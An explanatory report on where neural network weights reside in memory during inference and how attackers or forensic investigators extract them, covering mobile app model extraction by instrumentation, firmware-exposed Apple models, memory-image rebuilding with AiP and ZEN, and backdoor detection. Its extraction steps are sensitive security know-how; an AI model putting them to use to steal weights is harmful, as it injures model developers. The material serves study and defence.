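# Reading neural network weights from memory during inference: main memory, on-chip memory and the defences

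## Where weights sit during inference and who can read them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers learned during training. The weights determine what the network computes, together with the architecture, which is the number of layers and how they connect. Inference is the use of the trained network on new input, such as a photo to label or a question to answer. A large language model has billions of weights, and training one often costs millions of dollars. This is why Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who present a design for protecting models on phones in *FlexServe*, expect attackers to target the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model without the developer.

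Encrypting the stored file protects a model's weights only until someone runs the model. An ordinary processor can't compute with encrypted weights, so software or hardware has to decrypt them first, which leaves a readable copy in some memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TZ-LLM* that some providers encrypt their model files on phones, but the plaintext in memory remains at risk during inference.

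This report is about reading that copy. An attacker can also imitate a model without reading the copy, by querying the model through its normal interface and training another model on the answers. A third method is to measure the hardware's timing, power draw or electromagnetic emissions and infer parts of the model from the measurements.

### From the stored file to the arithmetic units

On a phone, each layer of a language model starts out in flash storage, as part of a file of several gigabytes. Wu and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, needs 7.5 GB at 8 bits per weight. The file stays in flash until someone deletes it, and it can stay encrypted the whole time because the phone doesn't compute with it there.

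When an app starts the model, software copies the weights into main memory, the DRAM chips outside the processor that the operating system manages. Ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB of it, according to Wang and colleagues. If the file is encrypted, the CPU usually decrypts the weights during the copy, so they arrive in main memory as plaintext. Decryption is quick, taking 0.9 seconds for 8 GB in Wang and colleagues' tests on a development board.

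A model often stays in memory much longer than the computation lasts. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant app that reads the phone's screen and picks the next tap. The app keeps its model loaded for five minutes after each task, and unloading it sooner would mean a nine-second wait at the next one. Battery drain is a reason to unload the model, but the researchers cut the phone's standby draw with a loaded model from 0.76 to 0.22 watts, which weakens that reason to clear the weights from memory.

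Where the weights go next depends on the hardware. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and on almost all phones it sits on the same chip as the CPU. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which the CPU, GPU and NPU share the same DRAM. The NPU can fetch the weights from there, so they don't have to be copied into a second large memory.

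A discrete accelerator, such as a data-centre card, has its own DRAM. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes how data moves in Google's TPU chips from the host computer's main memory, over a PCIe connection, into the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The smaller TPU v5e has 16 GB of HBM, and Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* gives 192 GB for each of the newer v7x chips.

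Weights stay in HBM for as long as the service runs because fetching them from the host for every step of text generation would be too slow. In a worked example from the same guide, a model with 200 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 400 GB, or 12.5 GB per chip when spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip has to read its whole share at every step, which takes about 10 milliseconds from HBM but would take about 0.8 seconds from the host over PCIe at 16 GB per second. The weights are in plaintext in HBM unless the hardware encrypts that memory. Whether another copy remains in the host's main memory depends on the software that loaded them.

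The weights go from either kind of DRAM to on-chip memory, a small, fast SRAM next to the arithmetic units. This memory holds 8 MB on the NPU of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, a phone chip. It is a scratchpad, which the program fills and empties explicitly, whereas a cache is managed by the hardware. GPUs have the same kind of memory, called local or shared memory, split into many small pieces. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) gives the size as 16 to 64 KB for each group of processing elements, or about 5 MB in total on one large AMD card.

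Weights for the Snapdragon's matrix unit must pass through the scratchpad because the unit's instructions can access only that memory, as *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) explains. They stay there only briefly. *T-MAN* (2025) reports that data moves from DRAM into the scratchpad at 40 to 60 GB per second, fast enough to replace all 8 MB in 0.2 milliseconds or less. Chen and colleagues' model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, streams 2.9 GB of weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, roughly 350 times the scratchpad's capacity.

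The weights finally reach the registers inside the arithmetic units. The Snapdragon's matrix unit works on blocks of 32 by 32 numbers, which take up 2 KB at 16 bits per number, and it needs them only while it multiplies. The weights are in plaintext here and in the scratchpad, even on chips that encrypt their DRAM. In *sNPU*, which proposes an NPU with built-in access checks, Feng, Feng and colleagues stress that memory encryption has this limit because a decryption engine turns the data back into plaintext as it enters the NPU.

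### Tiling

A scratchpad hundreds of times smaller than the model is often too small to hold a single weight matrix, so programs split the matrix into tiles and load them one after another.

How To Scale Your Model has an exercise with a matrix of 16,384 rows by 4,096 columns, which takes 64 MiB at one byte per weight. Suppose the scratchpad holds 8 MiB, and the program reserves half of it for weights and half for inputs and results. The program cuts the matrix $W$ into 16 tiles, $W_1$ to $W_{16}$, each with 1,024 rows and a size of 4 MiB.

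The layer multiplies $W$ by an input vector $x$ of 4,096 numbers to get 16,384 outputs. Each output depends on one row of $W$ only, so the program can work through the tiles separately:

$$y_i = W_i\,x, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 16,$$

where $y_i$ holds the 1,024 outputs that belong to tile $i$. It runs like this:

1. The hardware copies $W_1$ from DRAM into the reserved half of the scratchpad.
2. The matrix unit multiplies $W_1$ by $x$ and puts $y_1$ in the other half.
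3. The hardware copies $W_2$ into the same place as $W_1$, which destroys the scratchpad's copy of $W_1$.
4. The cycle repeats until $W_{16}$ has had its turn and all 16,384 outputs exist.

At the Snapdragon's 40 to 60 GB per second, each tile takes about 0.07 to 0.1 milliseconds to load, and the whole matrix takes about 1.1 to 1.7 milliseconds. At the end, the only tile left in the scratchpad is $W_{16}$. All 64 MiB stay in DRAM throughout, and loading starts again from $W_1$ for the next token.

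Real programs usually load the next tile while the matrix unit is still processing the current one, so parts of two tiles are present at once. The same principle applies to large accelerators. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, when a TPU generates text, each layer loads its weights chunk by chunk and then discards them.

An attacker who copies all of main memory once, at any time while the model is loaded, gets this matrix and all the others. A single copy of the scratchpad contains only a sixteenth of one matrix, so the attacker would have to capture each tile in turn to get the rest. In the example, the last tile, $W_{16}$, stays in the scratchpad after use until other data overwrites it, because nothing erases it.

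### Levels of access

Which of these copies someone can reach depends on their privileges on the machine. The table covers the simplest case, where the weights are in plaintext in main memory with no special protection, and is ordered from least to most access to the hardware.

| Level | What it controls | Weights in main memory |
|---|---|---|
| Another app | Its own process, meaning its own running program | Out of reach while the operating system keeps processes apart |
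| Root | The administrator account, which can request privileged operations from the kernel | Within reach where the kernel permits such requests |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, including memory management and device drivers | Within reach |
| Hypervisor | The layer beneath the kernel that runs whole operating systems as virtual machines | Within reach, for every virtual machine |
| Firmware | The built-in software that starts the chip and sets its protections; on Arm chips it includes a monitor more privileged than the hypervisor | Within reach |
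| Secure world | A separate, smaller operating system on Arm chips, with its own applications | Within reach |
| Physical access | The memory chips and the wires to them | Within reach, with no software permission at all |

A "privileged attacker" usually means someone who controls root, the kernel or the hypervisor, and can thus override the boundaries between programs. On a phone, this could be a curious owner, whom Wang and colleagues count among the people who might break into the operating system to take a model. Wu and colleagues put the Linux kernel, on which Android relies, at 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly reported vulnerabilities. That count doesn't measure how many of them would work on an up-to-date phone, but it explains why designers of protected inference tend to start by assuming that the kernel is compromised.

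### What page tables stop

The first row of the table differs from the others because of page tables. A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates on each access into the physical addresses of the memory chips, using page tables that the kernel maintains. If a physical page has no entry in an app's tables, the app has no address with which to read it. This is called process isolation, and it prevents a game from simply reading the language model in an assistant app on the same device.

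The kernel writes the page tables, so it can add an entry for any page and read the memory there. An attacker who has taken over the kernel can do the same. Encrypting the model file does not prevent this, because the weights have already been decrypted in memory for inference.

A hypervisor can take away some of the kernel's access to memory. It adds a second set of page tables, so the kernel's own tables map only to intermediate addresses, which the hypervisor's tables then map to physical memory. Once the hypervisor removes a page from its tables, the kernel cannot read that page through the CPU, whatever it writes in its own tables. Android's protected virtual machines rely on this. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* describes how their hypervisor, pKVM, uses these tables to track which party owns each page. This reduces the amount of code that must be trusted, but whoever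 controls the hypervisor can still read everything.

### Devices that bypass the page tables

Page tables restrict the CPU's access to memory. Network cards, GPUs and NPUs can reach memory by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes a block of memory without the CPU copying the data. Neither the kernel's page tables nor the hypervisor's restrict such a transfer, as QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* explains for its own operating system. Even if a hypervisor has blocked the kernel from reading the pages that hold the weights, the kernel still runs the device drivers, so a compromised kernel could have a device copy those pages into memory that the kernel can read.

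Closing this gap requires an IOMMU, which Arm calls an SMMU. This unit sits between devices and memory and uses its own tables to control which addresses each device can reach. The Android documentation calls removing pages from the CPU's tables "necessary but insufficient" and requires IOMMU hardware for DMA-capable devices. Android Open Source Project guidance extends the requirement to services in more privileged layers, since these can also access memory on a virtual machine's behalf.

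An IOMMU does little to protect against the kernel if the kernel controls it. More privileged software has to control its settings, and the designers of phone systems disagree on whether that is worthwhile. Under hypervisor-based protection, a privileged monitor must intercept every change to the IOMMU's configuration or check the addresses of the transfers themselves. Wang and colleagues consider this a drawback because both options slow down ordinary apps and add privileged code. Wu and colleagues build such a monitor anyway, but switch the protection on only while a protected model needs it. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, a proposal for encrypting weights on small devices, warns that a badly configured IOMMU, or a flaw in the firmware that configures it, can undo the isolation.

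The NPU is itself one of these devices, and the right place to check its accesses depends on how it reaches main memory. Feng and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for NPUs on the same chip as the CPU:

- The NPU has its own DMA engine and fetches data through an IOMMU.
- A DMA engine belonging to the wider system copies the data, and the NPU then reads it with load and store instructions. A memory management unit restricts what it can reach.
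- The NPU is coupled to a CPU core and uses the core's path to memory, including its cache. The CPU's own checks apply.

There is no common point where one controller could supervise all three. The checks also slow an NPU down, because it moves so much data. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, an IOMMU that could store 32 recent address translations slowed neural networks by nearly 10 percent, and one that could store only four slowed them by up to nearly 20 percent.

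With a discrete card, the weights move from main memory over PCIe to the card's own memory, so a copy of the host's DRAM may no longer contain them. This gives limited protection, because the weights pass through the host on their way to the card. A privileged attacker on the host can also copy them back unless the card itself blocks the transfer, since the card's driver normally runs in the host's kernel and PCIe carries data in both directions.

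### Trusted execution environments

In the cases described so far, more privileged software can read the memory of less privileged software. A trusted execution environment (TEE), by contrast, is an area of a processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read, even with full kernel privileges.

The version on phones is Arm TrustZone, which divides the chip into a normal world and a secure world. Android and its apps run in the normal world, and a small operating system with a few sensitive applications runs in the secure world. Hardware in front of the memory enforces the division without relying on page tables. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a controller marks up to eight contiguous regions of physical memory as secure and rejects any access to them from a CPU in the normal world. It also rejects DMA from any device not treated as secure, so an attacker cannot use such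 a device to read those regions.

TrustZone protects the secure world's memory from the normal world, but not the reverse. The secure world can access both memories, and the firmware monitor that switches between the worlds is at least as privileged. TrustZone therefore reduces the number of parties that must be trusted with the weights, but does not eliminate them. Among other TEEs, Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, while AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine and also shut out the hypervisor.

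TrustZone does not encrypt memory. An attacker who opens the device can cool the DRAM chips so that they keep their contents after power-off, or probe the wires between the chips and the processor. Neither the tables that control memory access nor the boundary between TrustZone's secure and normal worlds prevents these attacks. The weights must stay encrypted the whole time they are in DRAM to be protected.

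The scratchpad needs a different kind of protection because page tables, IOMMUs and TrustZone's memory regions control access by main-memory address. Feng and colleagues point out that a scratchpad entry has only an index within the scratchpad, not a main-memory address, so these checks cannot protect a tile once it is inside. Whether the next program can read that tile then depends on the accelerator's own hardware and software. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that a program could read data left behind by the previous program on several GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm.

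## Phone apps: encrypted models read after decryption

Many phone apps contain small neural networks that recognise faces, read identity cards or check that a live person is in front of the camera. Developers can encrypt these models' files to keep them secret. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe *Mind Your Weight(s)* as the first large study of how common this protection is and how well it works.

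### Finding the protected models

The researchers collected 12,711 Android apps labelled new or trending on Google Play and 34,042 recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. A program unpacked each app and searched it for the names of machine-learning libraries and for files that looked like models. It found 1,468 apps that ran machine learning on the phone, about 3 percent of the 46,753 collected.

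The true number is probably higher. In a test on 438 apps that people had checked by hand, the program missed 30 of the 219 that used machine learning, or 14 percent. All 30 used uncommon libraries. Sun and colleagues report a miss rate of 6.8 percent because they divide by all 438 apps, including those without machine learning.

To tell whether a model file was encrypted, the researchers measured its entropy, which expresses how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in the file:

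$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of bytes that have the value $b$. A file that repeats a single value has an entropy of 0. If all 256 values are equally common, each $p_b$ is 1/256 and the entropy is 8, the maximum. Encryption makes bytes look random, so encrypted files score very close to 8. Most unencrypted models in the 360 store scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99. Compressed files also score high, so the researchers excluded them by checking the file type.

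This test can be wrong in both directions. The threshold is the average for a sample of encrypted files, so an encrypted file slightly below that average counts as unencrypted. When the researchers later ran 23 Google Play apps that had passed as encrypted, they found that two did not use encryption.

By this measure, 602 of the 1,468 apps left their models unprotected, which is the 41 percent that other authors quote. An attacker can get one of these models just by downloading and unpacking the app. The overall figure depends heavily on the 360 store, which supplied 77 percent of the machine-learning apps and had the highest rate of encryption. On Google Play, 74 percent of the apps had no encrypted models.

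### Waiting for the app to decrypt

The other 866 apps needed a different approach. When such an app starts its model, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the encrypted file from storage. If the model comes from an outside supplier, the supplier's software may check the app's licence before it releases the key.
2. It decrypts the file into a buffer, a stretch of main memory reserved for the purpose.
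3. The machine-learning library reads the weights from the buffer and computes with them.
4. The app frees the buffer, so that the memory becomes available for other data.

After the app decrypts the weights, they stay in memory as plaintext until something overwrites the buffer. Someone who can read the weights from the app's memory during that time doesn't have to break the cipher or find the key, because the app has already decrypted them.

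Sun and colleagues installed the apps on their own phones and used an off-the-shelf instrumentation tool to insert extra code into the apps as they ran. By default, this code copied any sufficiently large buffer just before the app freed it, because by then the model was certain to be complete and decrypted. If that failed, the researchers copied the app's whole heap, the area where a program keeps data it creates while running, or intercepted the model as the app loaded or decrypted it.

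The default yielded 12 of the 15 extracted models that the paper lists, all from buffers that the app was about to free. Those apps had kept the plaintext until then without erasing it. The models were between 60 KB and 20 MB, far smaller than a language model of several gigabytes, and the researchers recovered them whole. They confirmed this by opening the copies with ordinary model-reading software. Rebuilding a model from raw bytes without such software is a separate problem.

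Some developers encrypted more than the model file. A loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The researchers still found the decrypted models in memory, because the app had to undo both layers before it could use them. Another app, which read text from images, also encrypted the code that ran the model. This defeated the researchers' default method, but a copy of the heap contained the weights.

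A malware detector took the opposite approach, leaving its model unencrypted but encrypting the description of the model's inputs. The model expected more than a thousand features of an app in a particular order, and a stolen copy would have been of little use without that list. Sun and colleagues recovered the list in the same way, by observing the detector as it decrypted the list.

### What the quoted figures count

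The researchers analysed 82 apps, got the machine-learning function to run in 29, and extracted a model from 18. That is 62 percent of the apps in which the function ran, or 22 percent of those analysed. The abstract gives an extraction rate of 66 percent, and its wording suggests that this applies to all apps with protected models, a much larger group than the one tested.

| Claim in the paper | Printed share | Underlying count | Recalculated share |
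|---|---|---|---|
| Apps with unprotected models | 41% | 602 of 1,468 | 41% |
| Individual models without protection | 77% | 4,254 of 6,522 | 65% |
| Apps that gave up a protected model | 66% | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Protected apps affected through shared models | 43% | 347 of 866 | 40% |

Sun and colleagues' slides for the paper repeat the count of 18 out of 29 and round it to two thirds. The count is 62 percent rather than 66, a small difference, but the size and choice of the sample matter more. The researchers picked the Google Play apps at random from those with encrypted models, but chose the Chinese apps for their popularity and variety. They also spent no more than two hours on each app and gave priority to those that looked easy. Many of the Chinese apps never loaded a model because registration required a local phone number or bank account. The rate therefore can't be applied to all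 866 protected apps, and the failure of some apps to load a model is not evidence of how strong their encryption is.

Sun and colleagues blame the limits of their tool for its failure to extract models from 11 of the apps that ran them. The tool could miss a model if, for example, the app managed its memory in an unusual way or didn't free the buffer during the test. They kept the tool simple to show what a moderately skilled attacker could do, and regard their result as a lower bound.

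The researchers counted 347 affected apps by comparing files and didn't run all of them. Many developers license a model from a supplier instead of training their own, so the same encrypted file appears in unrelated products. One model, which checks that a live person is present, was in 81 apps. An attacker who extracts it from the least protected of these apps also has the model used by the other 80.

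### Why the owner of the phone can do this

Instrumentation runs code inside the target app's process, where it can access the same memory as the app. A phone's owner can do this by gaining root or by installing a modified copy of the app. An ordinary app on an intact phone can't, because the operating system isolates processes and stops it from reading other apps' memory or inserting code into them. It would first have to exploit a flaw that gives it control of the system.

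Process isolation protects a phone's user from other apps, but it does little to protect the model's developer from the user. Every customer receives the same weights, so an attacker can install the app on their own phone, take as long as they like to extract the weights, and then use them anywhere.

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey that compares published attacks with what works in practice, states the same assumptions explicitly. Its "device-based" attacker has access to the device and its memory and knows how common machine-learning libraries arrange a model there. This attacker either starts the app or scans memory until a model appears.

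### Android since 2020

A more recent overview, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, selected from the literature from 2019 to 2025. According to the review, Nayan and colleagues studied more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 48.81 percent of all the models they found, or 33.83 percent counting each distinct model once.

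Those percentages, like Sun and colleagues' count of 602 unprotected apps, are for models taken from app packages, and they don't measure how often a memory read succeeds. The review reports that techniques for extracting models from memory work in the laboratory but often fail on real apps, which it attributes to poor reproducibility. Nayan and colleagues list only two earlier projects that read models from app memory. They reproduced Sun and colleagues' work, but the other project had not released its code. This limited evidence suggests that an attacker can't count on a ready-made tool for every app, but it doesn't show that decrypted models are safe from memory reads.

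The review also describes DeMistify, a 2024 tool that avoids much of the difficulty by using the app's own code to run the model. It identifies the smallest part of the app needed to do this, then generates scripts that run that part and bypass obstacles such as licence checks. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 82.73 percent. Reusing a model inside its app doesn't provide a copy of the weights, but that may not matter to a competitor who only wants the model's outputs. This was also a much larger test of encryption and obfuscation in working apps than that of Sun and colleagues, which covered 29 apps.

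### Apple's system models: reading the stored file

Reading a model from memory is unnecessary if its stored file is already readable. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, studied the models that Apple ships in its operating systems for tasks such as filtering text messages, predicting when a battery will finish charging and suggesting contacts. They gathered 1,137 artifacts (single model files, compiled bundles and loose weight files).

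Of these, 644 came from firmware images, the packages that Apple distributes publicly for installing its operating systems, so more than half of the collection required no access to a device. Another 30 came from an unlocked iPhone X. The remaining 463 came from a virtual iPhone, simulated on a computer, which the researchers had jailbroken to gain root access.

The researchers found learned parameters in plaintext in 368 artifacts, or 32 percent. Some file formats store weights in a form that any program supporting the format can read. For compiled bundles, the researchers' program interpreted a sample of up to 64 KiB from each weight file as 32-bit floating-point numbers. It classed the file as plaintext if at least 95 percent of the numbers were finite and their standard deviation was below one million. Encrypted data would normally fail the second condition because it resembles random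 bytes, which produce numbers up to about $10^{38}$ when read this way.

A sample that repeats one value, such as a long run of zeros, also passes, though it is weak evidence about the rest of the file. Agyemang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on such samples for 43 of the 281 weight files they classed as plaintext. Excluding those files reduces the exposed data from 370 to 177 MiB.

Apple does not necessarily encrypt the other 769 artifacts. The researchers saw no encryption in any of the container formats their program recognises, and they consider 368 a lower bound because a small sample can miss weights elsewhere in a file. However, they counted copies on different platforms separately, and all 22 model files of one type on the iPad were identical to those on the iPhone, so the number of distinct exposed models is lower than 368. The study covers only models that come with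 the operating system, so it can't be compared directly with Sun and colleagues' 41 percent, which is for apps from stores. It also leaves out Apple's watch and headset.

Apple signs and seals the part of storage that holds these files, which lets a device detect changes when it starts up but doesn't hide the contents. The researchers ran their demonstrations outside the restrictions that apply to apps, so it is unclear whether an ordinary app on an intact iPhone can open the files. Someone who only wants the weights has little need for such an app, since the firmware image contains them.

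### Obfuscation, anti-debugging and remote loading

Developers can make a memory read more laborious by obfuscating the model, which hides what its parts are. Some machine-learning libraries remove the names of the layers, and others turn the model into program code. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe more elaborate methods, such as ModelObfuscator, which disguises a model's structure and parameters without changing its predictions but makes the app larger. CustomDLCoder generates a program with no separate model file for an attacker to find.

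In both cases the app still has to supply the weights to the processor, so an attacker who copies the memory gets them too, but must then work out which weights belong to which layer. Even that may be unnecessary, because an attacker can run an obfuscated model as a black box without understanding it, as Sun and colleagues point out. Some designs in the review scramble the weights themselves and rely on a trusted execution environment to unscramble them, so their security comes from the hardware.

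An app with anti-debugging checks looks for signs of a debugger, an instrumentation tool or a rooted phone, and won't run if it finds any. There is little published evidence on how well this protects models. Sun and colleagues mention that they couldn't instrument some of the Google Play apps, but they don't say how many or whether the developers had intended this. These checks would stop someone who relies on a standard tool with standard settings. But they are part of the app and run on the attacker's phone, so the attacker can alter them. Someone who controls the kernel can also copy the app's memory from outside, leaving nothing in the process for the app to detect.

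Remote loading keeps the model out of the app package, so nobody can get it just by unpacking the app. It also lets the developer refuse to send the model to a suspicious customer. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no models, and concluded that these apps must download the models when needed. Remote loading doesn't protect the model after delivery. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) note that an attacker with privileged access to the device can capture a model as it is loaded into memory, even if it arrived remotely or encrypted.

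A developer could also shorten the exposure by overwriting the buffer before freeing it. This would have blocked the method that produced 12 of the 15 listed models, and the attacker would then have to copy the model earlier, during loading or use. Erasing a large model promptly is also awkward because it takes time to reload, as with Chen and colleagues' phone assistant.

All of these measures slow the attacker down, which can be useful. Eleven of the 29 apps withstood Sun and colleagues' simple tool. But an attacker has to do the work only once per model and could save a lot of money by doing it. Face++, a supplier of face-recognition software, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked without an internet connection.

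Sun and colleagues wrote to 12 companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One expected that malicious users might eventually get some model data but wouldn't be able to make practical use of it. The study gives little support for this, since more than 81 percent of the apps contained models that someone could use directly after extraction. Another company was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. Running the model in a trusted execution environment would keep the decrypted model out of the app's ordinary memory. However, 54 percent of the machine-learning apps used the phone's GPU, which programs inside such an environment couldn't easily access.

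## Memory images: rebuilding a model from raw bytes

Sun and colleagues could open the models from phone apps with ordinary software because the apps had decrypted complete model files. On a server or a car's computer, the weights in memory are often less orderly. By the time the model runs, its framework (a library for building and running neural networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow) has loaded the file and stored each layer's weights separately. A memory image (a copy of everything in memory at one moment) contains these weights among gigabytes of unrelated data.

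Someone with only the memory image can't run the model. They must find where each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weight matrix) begins and ends. They also need each tensor's shape and number format, the order of the layers, and the code that computes with them.

### Eight bytes, several matrices

Suppose an investigator finds these eight bytes in an image:

$$102,\ 46,\ 102,\ 178,\ 205,\ 52,\ 205,\ 56$$

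They could be four weights of 16 bits or eight weights of 8 bits:

| Number format | Values | Possible matrices (rows × columns) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.6 (rounded) | 1 × 4, 2 × 2, 4 × 1 |
| 8-bit signed integer | 102, 46, 102, −78, −51, 52, −51, 56 | 1 × 8, 2 × 4, 4 × 2, 8 × 1 |

The 16-bit reading assumes that the less significant byte comes first, as it does on most processors. The 8-bit reading is incomplete, because programs usually multiply 8-bit weights by a scale factor stored elsewhere. For example, the first weight is 0.51 with a factor of 0.005, but 0.102 with a factor of 0.001.

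Even someone who knows the format and the shape can end up with the wrong matrix. Some programs store a matrix row by row and others column by column, and the two readings give different results for the same input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & -0.2\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.3\\ 1.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.3\\ -0.2 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\ 1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

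Absurd values can show that a format is wrong, and Agyemang and colleagues used such a test to find plaintext weights in Apple's files. But in this example both formats give reasonable values. The values are also little help in working out the shape. A block of 864 weights could have any of 24 matrix shapes, from 1 × 864 to 864 × 1, or one of even more shapes with three or four dimensions.

### How AiP uses the framework's records

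The framework needs all this information to run the model, so it keeps records of it in memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a forensic tool, AiP, that finds these records and uses them to interpret the weights.

If the model runs on a GPU, the records and the weights are in different places. The researchers found that the GPU's memory contained only long runs of plain numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ended and the next began. The records were in main memory, under the CPU's control. AiP therefore takes an image of each memory and connects them roughly as follows:

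1. It finds the Python program in the operating system's list of running processes and goes through the objects that the Python interpreter is keeping track of.
2. It looks for an object built like a neural network and follows the pointers in it, which are stored memory addresses, to the individual layers.
3. For each layer, it reads the name, the shape, the number of weights and the device that holds them.
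4. It finds the tensor record that matches this description and takes the address of the weights from it. If the address belongs to the GPU, AiP looks it up in the GPU image and copies the expected number of values from there.

For example, the first layer of MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition network, has 864 weights in a 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 array. AiP found three candidate records for this layer and rejected two because their addresses didn't lead to the GPU's memory and the program no longer used them. Main memory often contains such leftover records.

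AiP then puts the weights into arrays of the right shape and loads them into an empty copy of the network on the investigator's computer. The researchers call this rehosting.

Oygenblik and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the tensors in GPU memory without the records on the CPU side. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) disagree. In *CloakLM*, they argue that serving software lays out weights so regularly that the raw bytes reveal layer boundaries and shapes, and they therefore propose scrambling the layout in GPU memory. The disagreement matters less for a model that closely follows a published design, because the attacker can look up the shapes.

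### Thirty recovered models

The researchers tested AiP on five networks, each in three versions of TensorFlow (2.2, 2.3 and 2.4) and three of PyTorch (1.6, 1.10 and 1.11). The models ran on a Linux computer with 16 GB of main memory and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. AiP recovered every layer and the full number of weights for all 30 models.

To check the result, the researchers ran each model on the same test data before and after recovery. The accuracy was identical in all 30 cases, and it didn't vary between versions of the same framework:

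| Network | Test data | Weights, TensorFlow / PyTorch (millions) | Accuracy before and after, TensorFlow / PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | Traffic signs (LISA) | 94.6 / 60.3 | 97.3% / 97.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | Traffic signs (LISA) | 21.4 / 3.2 | 97.9% / 98.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 6.5 / 6.5 | 82.6% / 64.1% |
| VGG16 | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 16.5 | 72.1% / 66.5% |
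| LSTM | Film reviews (IMDB) | 2.8 / 0.9 | 84.2% / 79.5% |

This is good evidence that AiP assembles the models correctly, because a wrong shape or a misplaced layer would normally ruin the accuracy. It is weaker evidence that every weight is right, since a few wrong values among millions might not change the score. The 30 models are also only five different networks, each in six versions of the software. The largest is about 380 MB at 32 bits per weight, a small fraction of the size of a language model with billions of weights.

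The time needed to rebuild a model depended more on the framework than on the model's size. PyTorch models took between one and eleven minutes, because pointers lead directly from the model to its tensors. In TensorFlow some of these pointers are missing, so AiP had to search memory for matching records and discard the invalid ones, as many as 849 for one ResNet152 model. This took between 17 minutes and almost six hours.

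AiP also needs a description of each framework's internal records, which change between versions. Each additional version required three to five new definitions. The researchers have published the code and sample memory images for two models, but not the original images, which they say were too large and subject to restrictions. They estimate that repeating one of their experiments takes six days of work, two days of computing and 2 TB of storage.

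### Why investigators want the running model

An investigator can't always rely on the developer's stored copy of the model, which may be encrypted or on a server in another country. It may also differ from the model on the device, because some systems continue to learn after delivery. Oygenblik and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. Someone may have fed the car doctored images after delivery to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern, which the developer's copy wouldn't contain.

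To simulate this, the researchers trained two traffic-sign networks on data that included doctored images, producing 24 models with backdoors. One test for backdoors, which only queried the models, took 41 to 58 hours per model and found none of them. The other test inspected the weights that AiP had recovered. It identified the affected type of sign in all 24 models, taking about an hour and a half per model, but also raised four false alarms. Even with up to six more hours for recovering the weights, this approach was much faster.

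In a second experiment, the researchers took ten memory images of each of two models, five minutes apart, while the models were learning. Partway through, they introduced doctored data to plant a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98 percent in one model and 100 percent in the other. Every recovered copy behaved like the running model at the time of the image, so an image can preserve a version of the model that was never saved as a file.

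A thief with the same two images could rehost the model in the same way an investigator does.

### Recovering the code as well

AiP recovers a model's weights, shapes and layer types, but not the code that implements the layers. This is enough for a standard network, since any copy of PyTorch can already compute its layers. But many companies add their own layers to an open model, and nobody can run those layers from the weights alone. Exporting the model to ONNX, a common exchange format, doesn't help, because ONNX covers standard layers and whoever exports a custom layer has to supply its definition.

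*Achieving Zen* (2026), by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, presents ZEN, a tool that also recovers this code. Python translates source code into bytecode, a compact set of instructions for its interpreter, and keeps the bytecode in memory while the program runs. ZEN collects the bytecode and selects the functions that the model's layers use. In a simulated investigation of a drone, this selection reduced 59,054 functions to 342.

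ZEN compares the layers and the code with a collection of well-known models to find the one the developer started from. It then identifies the functions the developer changed or added, and patches them into an ordinary installation of the original model instead of rebuilding the rest of the software, such as the correct version of every library. The drone's model was a variant of YOLOv5, an open model that detects objects in images, with three changed functions and eight new ones.

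The researchers tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3. ZEN identified the right original every time and got all 21 running. Seven of the models were already in ZEN's collection of originals, so the other 14, which were customised, are the more informative test. Developers had changed between 3 and 83 percent of the functions in these 14 models. The ONNX route failed for all of them except a YOLOv5 variant whose changes were only in the code around the model.

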